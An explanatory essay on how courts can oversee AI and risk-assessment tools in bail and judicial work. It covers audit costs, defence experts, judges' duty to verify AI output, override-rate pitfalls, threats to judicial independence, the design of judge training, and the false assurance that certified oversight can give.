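A judge who lacks technical knowledge can get help from an expert or an adviser. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, an American federal judge may appoint an expert, who must share any findings with both sides and whom both sides may question. Judges sometimes use a technical adviser instead, who explains the subject to them in private and does not testify. Using an adviser is quicker, but the lawyers may never hear an explanation that influenced the decision, so they cannot correct any errors in it.

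Neither arrangement suits a four-minute bail hearing. A court could instead commission one audit of the tool and use it in every case, and both lawyers could question the audit whenever it mattered. If an analyst charged $100 an hour and worked for six weeks, the audit would cost $24,000. A judge who hears 18 cases a day for 250 days a year hears 4,500 cases. For that judge's cases alone, the audit would cost about $5 each, or less than $2 if it stayed valid for three years.

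The defence needs its own expert, because a court's expert has no duty to look for weaknesses in the tool that would help a particular defendant. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a poor defendant whose sanity will be a significant issue at trial must have access to a psychiatrist. It did not consider statisticians or bail hearings. A public defender's office could employ one analyst for all its clients, as long as the county gave that person the same records as the official auditor. An expert can do little without such access, as in *Loomis*, where the company kept the tool's weights secret.

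Most bail cases call for cheaper help than an expert. Paying for a lawyer to meet the client before the hearing would probably do more to address input errors.

### Who must verify an AI output

In an October 2026 position statement, quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), the judiciary of England and Wales requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. That judge remains "fully accountable". Judges may use only approved tools, with web access turned off. The statement also covers training, pilots and governance. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary addresses it to senior judges working with court administrators and the Ministry of Justice.

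This settles who is responsible, which many American courts leave vague. It also leaves all the checking to the person Banks considers overloaded. How much work that involves, and which errors it catches, depends on what "verify" means. Suppose a tool condenses a 400-page file into 50 statements, each with a page reference. Checking the references at a minute each takes 50 minutes and will reveal any statement that the file does not support. It will not reveal an important passage that the summary left out. To find that, the judge has to read the whole file, which takes more than 13 hours at two minutes a page and leaves little reason to have a summary.

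In its pilots, the judiciary tested how much human checking each of several tasks needed, including summaries, transcripts, redaction and chronologies. Publishing the results would be valuable because they could show that some outputs need only a sample check and others a complete check.

How much a judge has to check also depends on how the court divides the work between judge and machine. Some tasks are separate from the judge's own, such as transcribing a hearing or sorting documents by date. Everyone at the hearing can correct the transcript because they heard what was said, and sorting documents does not change them. If the court tests the software well on such a task, the judge does not have to redo it. Checking is harder when judge and machine work on the same question, as they do with a draft judgment or a recommendation to detain, because the judge can check the answer properly only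 by working it out again.

England may also place duties on the people who bring AI material to court. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has recommended that witnesses and experts declare when they have used AI to prepare a statement or report, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). A declaration would inform the judge of AI use that is hard to detect from the writing, but it would not identify which sentences to doubt.

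The EDPS checklist starts with the organisation rather than the individual overseer. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, rest periods after demanding decisions, and audits of a sample of decision logs. Judges could rarely arrange any of these themselves. However, the checklist is a self-assessment for EU institutions, and bail courts don't have to follow it. The EDPS states that nobody should use it as a formal test of compliance.

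The checklist's measures can be hard to interpret. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the checklist, notes that a very low rate of overrides may mean that the system works well or that staff rely on it too much. A high rate is also ambiguous, because the fault may lie with the tool, the training or the screen. The share of planted mistakes that staff catch is more informative, provided that the court also reports the false-alarm rate, since a judge who questioned everything would score well on detection alone.

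### Judicial independence

Judges may object, with reason, that tests and oversight bodies would let officials influence their rulings. An agency that could withhold certificates could decide who hears cases, and a judge who knew that someone was counting overrides might follow a bad recommendation to keep the count low. Virginia's 15 per cent limit on overrides by pretrial officers shows that an override rate can easily become a target.

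A court can avoid most of the threat to judicial independence by having judges run the scheme, limiting tests to factual errors in old case files, giving each judge their own results in private, and publishing only averages. If an oversight body suspends a faulty tool, judges are still free to decide each case, as they were before the court bought it. The present arrangement arguably threatens independence more, because a judge who cannot find out how often a score is wrong has to rely on whoever supplied it.

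AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making* describes a research project in the Netherlands. It warns that if everything is left to individual judges, they may use their discretion so differently that defendants get unequal treatment and the court loses the consistency it wanted from the system.

### Cost

Nine hours of lectures, as in Pakistan, and 60 test files at four and a half minutes each would take a judge 13 and a half hours. That equals the hearing time in two daytime shifts at the city court Shroff and Vamvourellis studied. Two days per judge is a lot for a court that already has too few judges, and judges would need training again whenever the software changes. The EDPS checklist calls for reviewing oversight procedures after every update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

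Simple tools keep this cost down, since the PSA's nine facts change far less often than a language model does. Courts could also share test files, although each would have to add local records and its own grid. A county that cannot afford even a shared test has good reason to spend what money it has on a clerk who checks entries, because the clerk both finds errors and saves judges' time.

### Who designs the course

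The Manne study also points to a risk of capture, because whoever runs a popular course can influence a large share of judges. In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative* presents the institute as part of a much larger network of legal education that conservatives have funded and run for decades. Supporters could reply that the judges had simply learned sound economics, and the Manne study cannot settle that dispute.

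Whoever teaches a course on risk tools could bias it. The company that sells a tool knows it best but would readily teach judges to trust it, while a campaign group might teach them to distrust every score. In Pakistan, the researchers who built JudgeGPT also taught the course and evaluated the results, though random assignment limits how much this could have skewed the main comparison.

Courts could publish the syllabus and let prosecutors and defence lawyers comment on it. When a course has too many applicants, as the Manne programme often did, the court could draw lots for the places. A lottery costs almost nothing, and comparing the judges who got places with those who didn't would show within a year or two whether the course had made judges more accurate, or only harsher or more lenient. Sciarra suggests that people who train justice professionals should treat monitoring and evaluating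 AI as a major part of their task, and these trainers could start by evaluating their own courses.

### False assurance

Trained and certified overseers may make a poor tool look safe. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks of AI, but strong evidence that it makes people more willing to accept AI. Green raises the same objection, and certifying overseers could make the problem worse. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which the checklist builds on, also rejects using a human reviewer to deflect responsibility for what a system does.

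More modest claims would help. A court could state, for example, that its judges found 70 per cent of planted input errors and wrongly questioned 10 per cent of sound reports, and that the test did not cover predictions. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of whether human control works, because oversight without it may even leave people worse off. Under such a rule, certificates would expire and courts would have to disclose any decline in their results.

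The EDPS checklist adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should deal with the cause before putting the system into use. A county whose database often lists hearings under the wrong name should therefore repair the database before it teaches judges to spot the mistakes.
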